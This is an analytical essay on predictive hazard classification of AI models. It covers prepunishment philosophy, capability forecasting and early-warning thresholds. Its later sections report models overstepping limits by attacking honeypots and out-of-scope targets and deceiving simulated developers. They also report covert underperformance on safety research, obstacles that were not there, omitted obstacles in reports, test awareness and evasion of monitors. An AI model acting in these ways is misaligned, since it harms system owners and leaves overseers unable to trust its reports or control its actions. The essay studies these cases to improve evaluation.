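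The obvious remedy is to claim only that models on this trajectory acquire D *unless somebody intervenes*. Greene (2022), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, makes the corresponding point about "The Minority Report", Philip K. Dick's story in which mutants foresee murders and the police arrest the future killers. The mutants must be predicting what would happen if nobody intervened, rather than seeing the future, because the police prevent the murders.

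With this condition, premise 1 can stay true even when a developer heeds the warning. But it no longer supports the claim that the model *will* have D, and premise 3 must now cover everything that *would* acquire D if its makers followed their present plans. The conditional forecast is also hard to check. Once the developer has changed the run, the only direct way to find out what the old plan would have produced is to resume that plan from the checkpoint, which means building the model people were worried about.

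A forecast from the developer's own engineers is partly a prediction about how training works and partly a statement of what they intend to do. Philosophers have examined this kind of mixed prediction in a case about a speeding ticket.

### Fining a driver before he speeds

Christopher New's "Time and Punishment" (*Analysis*, 1992) describes a driver, Algy, who intends to break the speed limit at 10:31 the next morning on a remote Alaskan highway that the police cannot reach in time. He contacts Ben, a traffic policeman, and offers to pay the fine if Ben issues the ticket that day. If Ben waits until after the offence, Algy will flee. In Futility Closet's retelling, *Speeding Indeed* (2025), Ben dates the ticket for the next day and cashes the cheque, and Algy speeds as planned. New suggests that if the example is valid, the constraints against punishing people in advance may be "only epistemic,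 rather than moral".

*The Ethics of Prepunishment (Part One)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012) sets out two comparisons New used to defend this. Courts convict people of past crimes on proof beyond reasonable doubt, without certainty, and Ben has equally good proof about tomorrow. And if punishment restores a moral balance, its timing should matter no more than whether a customer pays for a television before or after delivery. Algy, who will commit the crime but hasn't yet, is in a different position from an innocent man who never will.

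Saul Smilansky replied in 1994 that Algy can still change his mind, even at the last minute. Smilansky called this a "window of moral opportunity" and argued that punishing Algy now fails to respect him as someone capable of not committing the offence. Lake describes the objection as essentially Kantian. New answered that taking Algy at his word might be more respectful than assuming that his will is weak. *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012) reports that New also doubted whether respect for moral agency explains why we may punish corporations, but finds this point underdeveloped.

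Much of this does not apply to classing an AI model as hazardous in order to protect people. The classification might lead a company to guard the weights more closely or limit who can use them. It does not punish the model, so nobody has to show that the model deserves it. Likewise, a health authority quarantines a traveller to prevent harm, not to punish them. Smilansky's complaint could still be made on behalf of the company if a regulator fined it or closed its business over a model that was not yet dangerous. Its force would then depend on whether companies are agents in the relevant sense, a question New raised and left open.

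New's argument gives only limited support to early classification. His moral balance requires that the crime take place, so he could not approve of a penalty that prevented it, whereas the whole purpose of a protective classification is to prevent the harm.

An objection by Roy Sorensen applies to AI better than either side of the original exchange does. As Greene reports it, Sorensen held that a crime can justify a verdict only by being a cause of that verdict, and tomorrow's speeding cannot cause today's ticket. Similarly, when testers find that a model can hack, the model's ability to hack should be one of the causes of their finding. A forecast has other causes, such as the scores of earlier models. Greene replies that a verdict can rest openly on a prediction, since present evidence causes the prediction. Applied to AI, his reply would justify saying "we expect this model to acquire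 D", but it would not justify a finding, from the same evidence, that the model has D.

Smilansky's window also applies to developers, who still have time to choose differently, so a classification that rests on their plans ought to lapse if they drop the plans. Criminal law already contains a rule of this kind. Greene cites the Model Penal Code, which many American states draw on. Under the code, people who intend to kill and take a "substantial step", such as lying in wait, can be guilty of attempted murder before they have hurt anyone, but they escape conviction if they abandon the plan completely and voluntarily. Legal theorists disagree about whether such laws punish the step taken or the murder that would have followed. Greene argues that on the second interpretation, punishment for predicted crimes already exists.

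The timing of the prediction also affects incentives. In *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, also by Greene, a company called MegaTech predicts on Monday which employees would steal from its vaults on Friday, and fires them. Employees who still have their jobs on Friday know the policy can no longer get them fired, so it doesn't deter them from stealing then. A rule that delays prediction until someone takes a substantial step towards the crime deters better. If the authorities make no prediction about a would-be murderer until he buys a gun, he has a reason not to buy one.

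AI developers would face the same incentives. If a regulator classified all of a company's future models as hazardous because of what its earlier models could do, the company couldn't avoid the label by training the next model more cautiously. If the regulator instead waited for a definite step, such as adding hacking exercises to the training data, the company could avoid the label by not taking that step.

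### Repairing the argument

The easiest repair is to weaken premise 3, so that something that will very probably acquire D may be *treated as* having D now. Feinberg describes a precedent in law, which lets an unborn child hold property. He calls such rights "placeholders" for those the child will have after birth, and compares them to a garden fence that protects flower beds long before there are any flowers. The rights lapse at once if the child dies before birth.

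Rules on embryo research have a similar basis. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* identifies the argument from potential as probably the best explanation of why such research should be restricted at all. Pereira Daoud and colleagues quote the Dutch Health Council, which held that an embryo's value depends on its potential to grow into an individual, but that other interests can outweigh this value because the development has only just begun. By analogy, a half-trained model might get some of the safeguards appropriate for a dangerous one, and more as training went on.

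With this change the argument works, but its conclusion is now a recommendation, and anyone who makes it has to justify the particular treatment with more than a forecast. For example, a well-funded thief could finish training a half-trained model, which is a good reason to guard its weights. There is much less reason to forbid staff to run the model inside a sealed test network if the danger is hacking and the model cannot yet hack. Pereira Daoud and colleagues take similar care with laboratory-grown structures that resemble embryos. Scientists do not yet know which of these structures, if any, have the potential to develop further, and the team concludes that extending embryo rules to them would be a precaution that needs its own justification.

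A second repair treats the project, rather than the model, as the hazard. The training run exists now, and its plan, budget, data and machines would bring D about. The OECD's definition of an AI hazard already allows this classification. The identity problem disappears because the same project lasts from the first checkpoint to the final one. Premise 3 also becomes unnecessary. Similarly, a leaking gas pipe is a hazard before the room holds enough gas to explode, and calling the pipe a hazard does not imply that the room holds that much.

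This is the better repair where it applies, because it doesn't go beyond the evidence, but it covers fewer cases than some critics would like. If the company cancels the training run, the hazard ends, and any danger from the remaining checkpoint depends on the checkpoint's own abilities. A model already on sale also doesn't become hazardous just because its maker is training a different one.

The last way to repair the argument is to claim that the design is already flawed and the AI lacks only the power to do harm. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would then cause a catastrophe, only its lack of knowledge and power prevents one now, and he says designers should treat this as a bug today.

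A system can pass the test without using unlimited power well, if it detects that something strange has happened and shuts itself down. For example, developers might plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button, but this fails if the gains come faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would have them build a system that detects the gains and pauses itself until they approve. He would use estimates of what the system cannot do only as a second line of defence. For instance, engineers might design an AI not to seek unapproved contact with the outside world, and still put its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

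Yudkowsky uses an analogy to answer the natural objection that this judges a system that will never exist, since no AI will be omnipotent. Suppose NASA found that a certain alignment of four planets would crash its software and make a rocket's engines explode. Its engineers would call this a major bug even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because a program that fails in one strange case is probably mishandling some more general one.

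The analogy is good advice for designers but less useful for classifying a model that already exists. NASA's engineers could simulate the alignment and watch the code fail, but nobody can give a language model omnipotence as an input. Testers can offer it modest powers in a simulation, but they would have to extrapolate again to unlimited power, a situation so unlike anything in training that the model may have no settled tendency in it. Most systems would probably fail the test, too. A half-trained model that made careless plans would be catastrophic if every plan came true, but so would a lot of software that nobody regards as dangerous. Yudkowsky proposed the test as a standard for advanced agents that act in the real world, and it is more convincing in that role than for sorting hazardous models from safe ones.

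The test also concerns a different property from the one the engineers forecast. They predicted an ability, but the test assumes the system has every ability, so its result can reveal only a propensity. If someone showed that the present weights would pursue harm whenever they had the means, that would be a finding about the system's current propensity and would not depend on how the system will develop.

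### An asteroid, a tiger cub and a checkpoint

Astronomers rightly call an asteroid on a collision course dangerous years before it arrives. Its current mass, position and velocity, together with gravity, determine where it will go. It does not have to acquire any new property to become a threat, and it will hit unless someone deflects it.

A tiger cub lacks the dangerous property because it is too small to kill a grown man. It needs food and care to grow, but the food does not make it a tiger. Eberl says the same of embryos, comparing the womb to an astronaut's spacesuit, which supports what the body can already do and adds no new powers. The adult will be the same animal as the cub. So premises 1 and 2 are about as secure here as they can be, but premise 3 still fails. A zookeeper would be wrong to say that the cub can kill a man, but sensible to order the strong cage now, and that decision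 needs only the weaker premise about how to treat the cub.

| | Asteroid | Tiger cub | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing today | Only its arrival | Size and strength | The dangerous ability |
| What would supply it | Motion and gravity | The cub's own growth, given food and care | Further training, on data the developer chooses |
| What happens if people do nothing | It hits | In the wild, it grows up; in a zoo, it starves | The file stays as it is |
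| Whether the later thing is the same thing | Yes | Yes | No, it is a new set of weights |
| An accurate warning | "This asteroid is dangerous" | "This cub will grow into a dangerous animal" | "This project will probably produce a dangerous model" |

Dependence on human choices cannot be the whole difference, since the zoo cub also depends on its keepers choosing to keep feeding it. Bioethicists have had this dispute over embryos in a laboratory dish. Louis Guenin argues that such an embryo can develop for only about ten days unless somebody takes the "discretionary action" of transferring it to a womb, and that its developmental potential ends there. Alfonso Gómez-Lobo objects that a baby does not lose its potential to grow up when its parents refuse to feed it.

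Whatever the right answer about embryos, a baby or a tiger cub is a poor model for a checkpoint, because further training supplies much of what the finished model will be able to do. A cub grows into a tiger whichever meat it is fed, but if two copies of a checkpoint are trained on different data, one may learn to break into networks while the other does not. The decisions about whether and how to continue training are therefore among the main causes of the danger.

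A company could make the model's case more like the asteroid's by automating its training, so that runs continued and new versions followed unless a person stopped them. Doing nothing would then lead towards the danger here too. Feinberg imagined a similar shift. If almost every woman became pregnant every year, people would regard an unfertilised ovum as a potential person, because fertilisation would be the normal course of events. Such automation would be a good reason to act sooner and to direct the action at the running training process.

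## How well dangerous properties can be predicted

The argument from a model's expected development rests on the factual premise that models on a given trajectory very probably acquire the dangerous property. How reliable this premise is depends on the property. Researchers can predict, to within a small margin, the average error of a model they have not yet trained. They have a much poorer record of predicting when a model will gain a particular skill, and almost no record of predicting how inclined the next model will be to misuse that skill.

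### Why a smooth curve can hide a sudden skill

In pre-training, a model learns by guessing the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a better model would have a lower loss.

A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the computing power C used in training:

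L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Engineers train a series of small models, find the values of E, A and α that best fit the results, and use those values to predict the loss of a much larger model. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power removes about 11% of the loss above E. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

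In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code.

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, the engineers in the earlier example would not know when their model would learn to hack, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. If one token in 100,000 comes from exploit code (programs that take advantage of software flaws), cutting the loss on that code from 2 to 1 would lower the average loss by only 0.00001.

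A break-in also takes many steps, and one mistake can ruin it. Suppose it takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, so that its chance of success is p^30. As p rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the chance of success rises from 0.1% to 4%, 21% and 74%. A tester who recorded only complete break-ins would see almost none for a long time and then a rapid rise, although the model had been improving steadily at each step.

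In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps in ability came from the scoring. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, instead of marking each one wholly right or wrong, the jumps mostly became smooth curves. Forecasters can extrapolate from such curves, but the owner of a network cares whether a whole break-in succeeds, and the success rate for that can still jump.

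More recent data suggest that loss is a poor guide to which abilities will appear. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began getting groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. Pachocki predicts further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but admits to not knowing what they will be. A developer could sensibly prepare for new abilities on the basis of this forecast, but it cannot justify classing a model as able to hack, because it names no dangerous property.

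Loss can also stay nearly flat while models become far more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. He concludes that nearly all the company's progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the graph is based on a small sample of code.

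### Forecasting a particular skill

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning models on a task made the jump in performance appear at a smaller model size, and that more fine-tuning data lowered that size further. So they fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, fitted a curve to the points at which the jump appeared, and extended the curve to estimate where it would appear with no fine-tuning.

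The researchers tested the method on four standard language benchmarks, including school mathematics and multiple-choice exams. In the best cases, they could tell whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. The largest training runs grew by roughly that factor each year in the early 2020s, so the method might give about a year's warning. The engineers with the half-trained model could apply it by fine-tuning the checkpoint on hacking exercises. If a handful of examples were enough to make it competent, they would have good reason to expect hacking ability in the finished model. The checkpoint may also already have the ability, since so little fine-tuning brought it out.

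Training a series of models is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided the expense by using around 100 models that other people had already released. Scores on standard benchmarks tend to rise together, and the team found that a single general factor accounted for about 80% of the variation between models. In simplified form, their method has two steps:

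S = u·log C + v

success rate = σ(w·S + b)

Here S is a model's general ability and σ is the same S-shaped curve used in educational testing. The constants u and v differ between families of models because some developers get more ability from the same computing power. The constants w and b depend on the task. The team fitted the curves to weaker models and used them to predict the performance of stronger ones. They found that results on simple benchmarks could predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. The method relies on a skill keeping its usual relation to general ability. If a developer trained a model specially on hacking, that relation would break and the forecast would be too low.

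In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a similar two-step approach to forecast agents' scores by date. After testing several methods on 38 existing models, they predicted general ability from release date, then agents' scores from general ability. In February 2025 they forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and that agents with only basic supporting software would solve 54%. Anthropic announced 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was close but slightly high. The team had expected any error to be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

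Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that dangerous properties can be predicted reliably. They argue that tests of today's models cannot reveal a coming breakthrough in training methods, and that a better way of using an existing model can sharply increase its capabilities without any new training. GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of the memory flaws in one hacking benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. A forecast based on the 5% result would have started from too low an estimate of what the model could already do.

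Their conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, since some forecasts of specific skills have been nearly right. But it is a fair warning about hacking, where an AI system's performance depends heavily on the supporting software.

### How forecasts have turned out

Over a single year, people have predicted benchmark scores fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, respondents expected 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, which tests cybersecurity, the skill most relevant to a break-in. They expected 62% and the result was 82%.

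Longer forecasts have done badly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at predicting world events). Almost everyone underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI timelines, had himself predicted in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI passed 50% a year before that.

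Todd predicted higher scores than most forecasters on both benchmarks, yet the respondents in Epoch AI's survey had been almost exactly right about FrontierMath for the end of 2025. A company classifying models by forecast would need to know beforehand which forecasters to trust.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions each with a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

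Most of these misses came from a single misjudgement about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the acceleration to around the arrival of reasoning models, though one of the four measures it examined, an index that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration. The record therefore does not show that forecasters would miss by as much when the pace of progress is steady, but nobody has found a way to predict when that pace will change.

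Pre-training loss also departed from its earlier trend in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI had published for its models, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

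This is consistent with the scaling law, which relates loss to computing power for one way of building a model, whereas the two lines relate loss to time. To predict when a model will reach some level, a forecaster must also predict how much a company will spend and what its researchers will discover. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing, and a smaller part to AI's contribution to the work. Engineers halfway through a training run are better placed to make predictions than an outside forecaster, because they already know their budget and methods.

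Even the starting point of a forecast can be uncertain. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human programmer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. At that pace, the best model of February 2026 would have completed tasks of about three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The whole interval lies above the earlier trend, and its upper bound is about 13 times its lower bound, so the capability of a model that already existed was still very uncertain.

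Benchmark trends may also overstate what models do in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they do so greatly, based on data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. By Naam's account, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. A forecaster can therefore underestimate benchmark scores while overestimating performance on the work the benchmark is meant to represent. For a hazard, the relevant outcome is success against a defended network, for which a benchmark score is only a proxy.

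### Rare behaviour and shifts in character

A harmful tendency may appear so rarely that ordinary testing misses it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test what a model would do when millions of people used it. For each query, they estimated the probability that the model would give a bad answer, rather than counting the bad answers it gave. They could often calculate this probability from those the model assigned to words, even if the bad answer never appeared.

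They then look at the worst queries in the test. The statistics of extreme values suggest that −ln p for the worst of n queries shrinks as a power of n:

−ln p ≈ K·n^(−γ)

Suppose the worst of 100 queries would produce a harmful answer one time in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 queries one time in 1,000. If p is the probability of a harmful answer, −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If every further tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces it by another quarter, the worst of a million queries will produce a harmful answer about one time in 18. In the team's experiments, which tested for help with dangerous chemistry and attempts by a model to gain power, among other behaviors, such forecasts could hold for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained.

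This forecast concerns a danger that is already present. The weights stay the same and only the number of users grows, so a good result is evidence for claim (b), that the model could or would do harm now. The forecast depends on future queries resembling the test queries, but people deliberately searching for a harmful answer will find worse queries than a random sample contains.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that predicts how a model's traits will change when its weights change. The researchers prompted a model to display a trait, such as malice, flattery or making up facts, and then to avoid it. They recorded the model's internal activity in both cases and subtracted one average from the other. The result, a persona vector, is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait.

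"Persona Vectors" reports experiments on two open-weight models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on many datasets. The more fine-tuning moved a model along the vector for a trait, the more strongly the model displayed that trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. The change could also be predicted before training by comparing the dataset's answer to each question with the answer the model would have given by itself, and measuring how much further along the vector the dataset's answer lay. Datasets with large differences tended to produce large shifts in character.

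A developer could use this method to reject a dataset predicted to make a model more malicious, which would help prevent that outcome. The method works only for traits that someone has thought to look for. Reinforcement learning is harder to screen this way because the model generates its own answers during training, so there is no fixed dataset to examine beforehand. The experiments covered only short fine-tuning runs on small models, and predicting the character of a new flagship model is a much larger task.

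### Misbehaviour from one model to the next

Extrapolating from the behavior of earlier models is the obvious way to predict how a new generation will behave, but it can work badly, as it did for OpenAI's 2026 models.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a follow-up test built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Testers planted honeypots, which are tempting targets that a model has no permission to attack, in the surrounding security systems. They switched off the safeguards that would normally block such an attack and counted how often each model targeted the honeypots instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol often did so, while its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

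Britain's AI Security Institute compared the same two models and found the reverse. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the institute gave them simulated hacking tasks with a limited scope. The institute recorded how often they went outside that scope and completed a supply-chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra completed these attacks several times as often as Sol, and sometimes invented identities to deceive the simulated developers. The older GPT-5.5 never completed one in a smaller set of runs. When the testers stated explicitly that anything not listed was off limits, Astra's rate fell substantially.

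Astra also had a fault that nobody had seen in Sol. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes how staff who asked the model to help with safety research noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI researchers tested this by taking identical programming tasks and changing only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research into making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version.

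| What testers measured | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model went for forbidden targets in OpenAI's honeypot test | GPT-5.6 Sol: 56% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Runs with a completed supply-chain attack in the British test | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| Shortfall on tasks presented as safety research | GPT-5.6 Sol: almost none | GPT-6 Astra: 6 percentage points |

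Anyone extending the trend from Sol's honeypot result would have expected Astra to be at least as bad. In the meantime, OpenAI had trained Astra with particular attention to security restrictions, so the earlier result may have contributed to the improvement. The exact rates are also uncertain, because *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while the other document reports 56% for an evaluation with the same description.

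Later versions showed no consistent trend either. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company cancelled the model's release because, although it was better than its predecessor at complex tasks, it was worse at staying within users' limits and less reliable in describing what it had done. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions, but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, by contrast, was better than Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but broke out far less often in the sandbox tests that Help Net Security reported.

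The shortfall on safety research might have been predictable over a shorter period. When OpenAI went back through Astra's training, it found that the gap had grown from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. Engineers could have detected the trend by measuring the gap at successive checkpoints, but they had no test for it until colleagues complained. The cause remains uncertain. When the researchers excluded every run in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 points, and OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that an instruction to be careful made the gap 50% wider, which fits that explanation.

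### When a model suspects a test

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the honeypot result because a model may avoid a honeypot when it recognises one. If the objection is right, the drop from 56% to zero could mean only that Astra is better than Sol at recognising honeypots.

There is good evidence that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. The newsletter Transformer reports that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested much more often than Sol's. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so it may notice tests more often than its written reasoning shows. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that its own tests of Astra had lost much of their value. METR's *Notes* summarises work in which Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests.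 Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

But a model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. The British tests were simulations too, and Astra misbehaved more in them. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway because it seemed harmless. The institute acknowledged that awareness of the simulation could have affected the results. A model may behave better than it would outside the test if it believes it is being graded, or more recklessly if it believes nothing real is at stake. Test awareness therefore makes the rates unreliable, and it is unclear whether they are too low or too high.

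A partial remedy is to test systems on ordinary work, which should look less like a trap. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's programmers, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, the flags come from monitoring, and the document also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. Some of the difference could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

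When a test finds no instances of a behavior, the number of runs also matters. If a model does something in none of 100 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Barnett and Thiergart also observe that, although a honeypot can reveal bad behavior, it cannot establish that the model would behave well elsewhere.

### How far ahead a classification could look

The engineers with the half-trained model have the best case for a predictive classification. They know how much training is left and what data it will use, and they can fine-tune the checkpoint to see how close the model is to being able to hack. If this evidence is consistent, they can reasonably apply strict security to the project before the model has that ability. Snell and colleagues' results suggest that such predictions can reach ahead to about four times the computing power already used, and a change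 in training method would shorten that range.

One-year forecasts are good enough for deciding when to have safeguards ready, but often too imprecise for labelling a model. Suppose a company had decided at the start of 2025 that any model scoring 80% on Cybench would need stricter security. The median forecast of 62% would have led it, wrongly, to expect no such model that year. A one-year forecast can support a classification only if it exceeds the threshold by more than forecasters' usual error, which was 20 points on hacking. The recent record gives no usable margin of error for forecasts beyond a year.

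Propensities cannot be predicted as far ahead. Testers can estimate how often a model will misbehave in wider use while its weights stay the same, and a developer can screen a known set of training examples for traits it has learned to measure. Neither method justifies classing an untrained successor as deceptive or aggressive because its predecessor was. It would have been poor reasoning to label Astra this way because of Sol's 56%, or to trust it because of Sol's clean record on safety research.

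## Early-warning thresholds and safety margins

A developer can act on a forecast without classifying any model as dangerous. It can set an alert threshold, which is a level of ability below the dangerous one, and decide in advance what to do when a model reaches the threshold. The gap between the two levels is the safety margin.

An alert means testers have found that a model has reached the lower level, which is a fact about the model as it is now. The reason to act on it is a forecast that models may reach the dangerous level before the developer would otherwise be ready. Nobody has to call the current model dangerous, so the finding would still be true if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

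### What happens when a Google model sets off an alert

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the critical level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to raise expected harm by a severe amount.

Google uses "early warning evaluations", tests built around specific threats, to measure how close a model is to a critical level. Testers try to give the model suitable supporting software and extra computing power, so that the results also cover systems people are likely to build with it. The company sets an alert threshold for each critical level, using expert judgement as well as test scores. An alert means that a model may reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment.

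Staff then work out how near the model is to the critical level, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, such as tighter security for the weights, monitoring of users and training the model to refuse harmful requests. But a hacking model still below the critical level counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release, even after an alert. Its classification stays the same while the company prepares for a more capable model.

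The April 2026 version of the framework also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Like the alert thresholds, these levels lie below the critical levels. However, a model at a tracked level may already pose a heightened risk of the lesser harm, while a model can trigger an alert without posing any such risk.

If the risk remains acceptable and the model turns out to be far from the critical level, the response plan may include moving the alert threshold. This is sometimes justified. A model might score well on questions about hacking and still fail at every realistic attack, in which case the threshold was set too low. But a company could also move the threshold to avoid acting on an inconvenient warning. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) warns of motivated reasoning, in which staff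 facing a deadline dismiss early warnings as false and spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal. A company could guard against this by stating, before it runs the tests, what evidence would justify moving the threshold.

The framework gives no figure for the distance between an alert threshold and a critical level, and its glossary describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier". It also sets no fixed schedule for full assessments. Google carries them out before it first releases a new frontier model and repeats them for later versions that are substantially more capable. It may test more often, or adjust its alerts, if progress speeds up. Whether that margin is enough depends on how fast models improve and how long Google needs to respond.

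### How wide the margin must be

Suppose a model crosses the alert threshold the day after a test. The company doesn't notice until the next test, and starts installing safeguards only then. Its models may keep improving during this whole period. The safety margin must therefore cover the fastest plausible growth in capability over both the testing interval and the time needed to install safeguards. It must also allow for measurement error, because a model may be more capable than its score suggests.

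If ability doubles every d months, the alert belongs at

A = H / (m · 2^((t + s)/d))

Here H is the level at which danger begins, t is the number of months between tests, and s is the number of months needed to install safeguards. The factor m allows for measurement error. It is 1 if the tests are exact, and 2 if a model may be twice as capable as it appears.

A company might measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, and judge that danger begins at tasks of 40 hours. If it tests every three months and safeguards take five months to put in place, up to eight months can pass between a model crossing the alert threshold and the safeguards being ready. If task length doubles every four months, it will double twice in that time, so the alert threshold should be a quarter of 40 hours, or 10 hours.

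Now suppose task length starts doubling every two months. Eight months then contains four doublings, so the alert should be set at 2.5 hours. If a company left it at 10 hours, its safeguards could be ready too late. In the worst case, the model reaches 10 hours just after a test, the next test detects this three months later, and the model reaches 40 hours a month after that. The safeguards are ready four months later, when the newest model can complete 160-hour tasks.

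Halving the doubling time squares the margin, here raising it from a factor of 4 to a factor of 16. The growth rate is therefore the most important number in the formula, and forecasters have recently misjudged it, most obviously when progress accelerated in 2026. A developer who uses the average of past growth will have too small a margin when progress speeds up.

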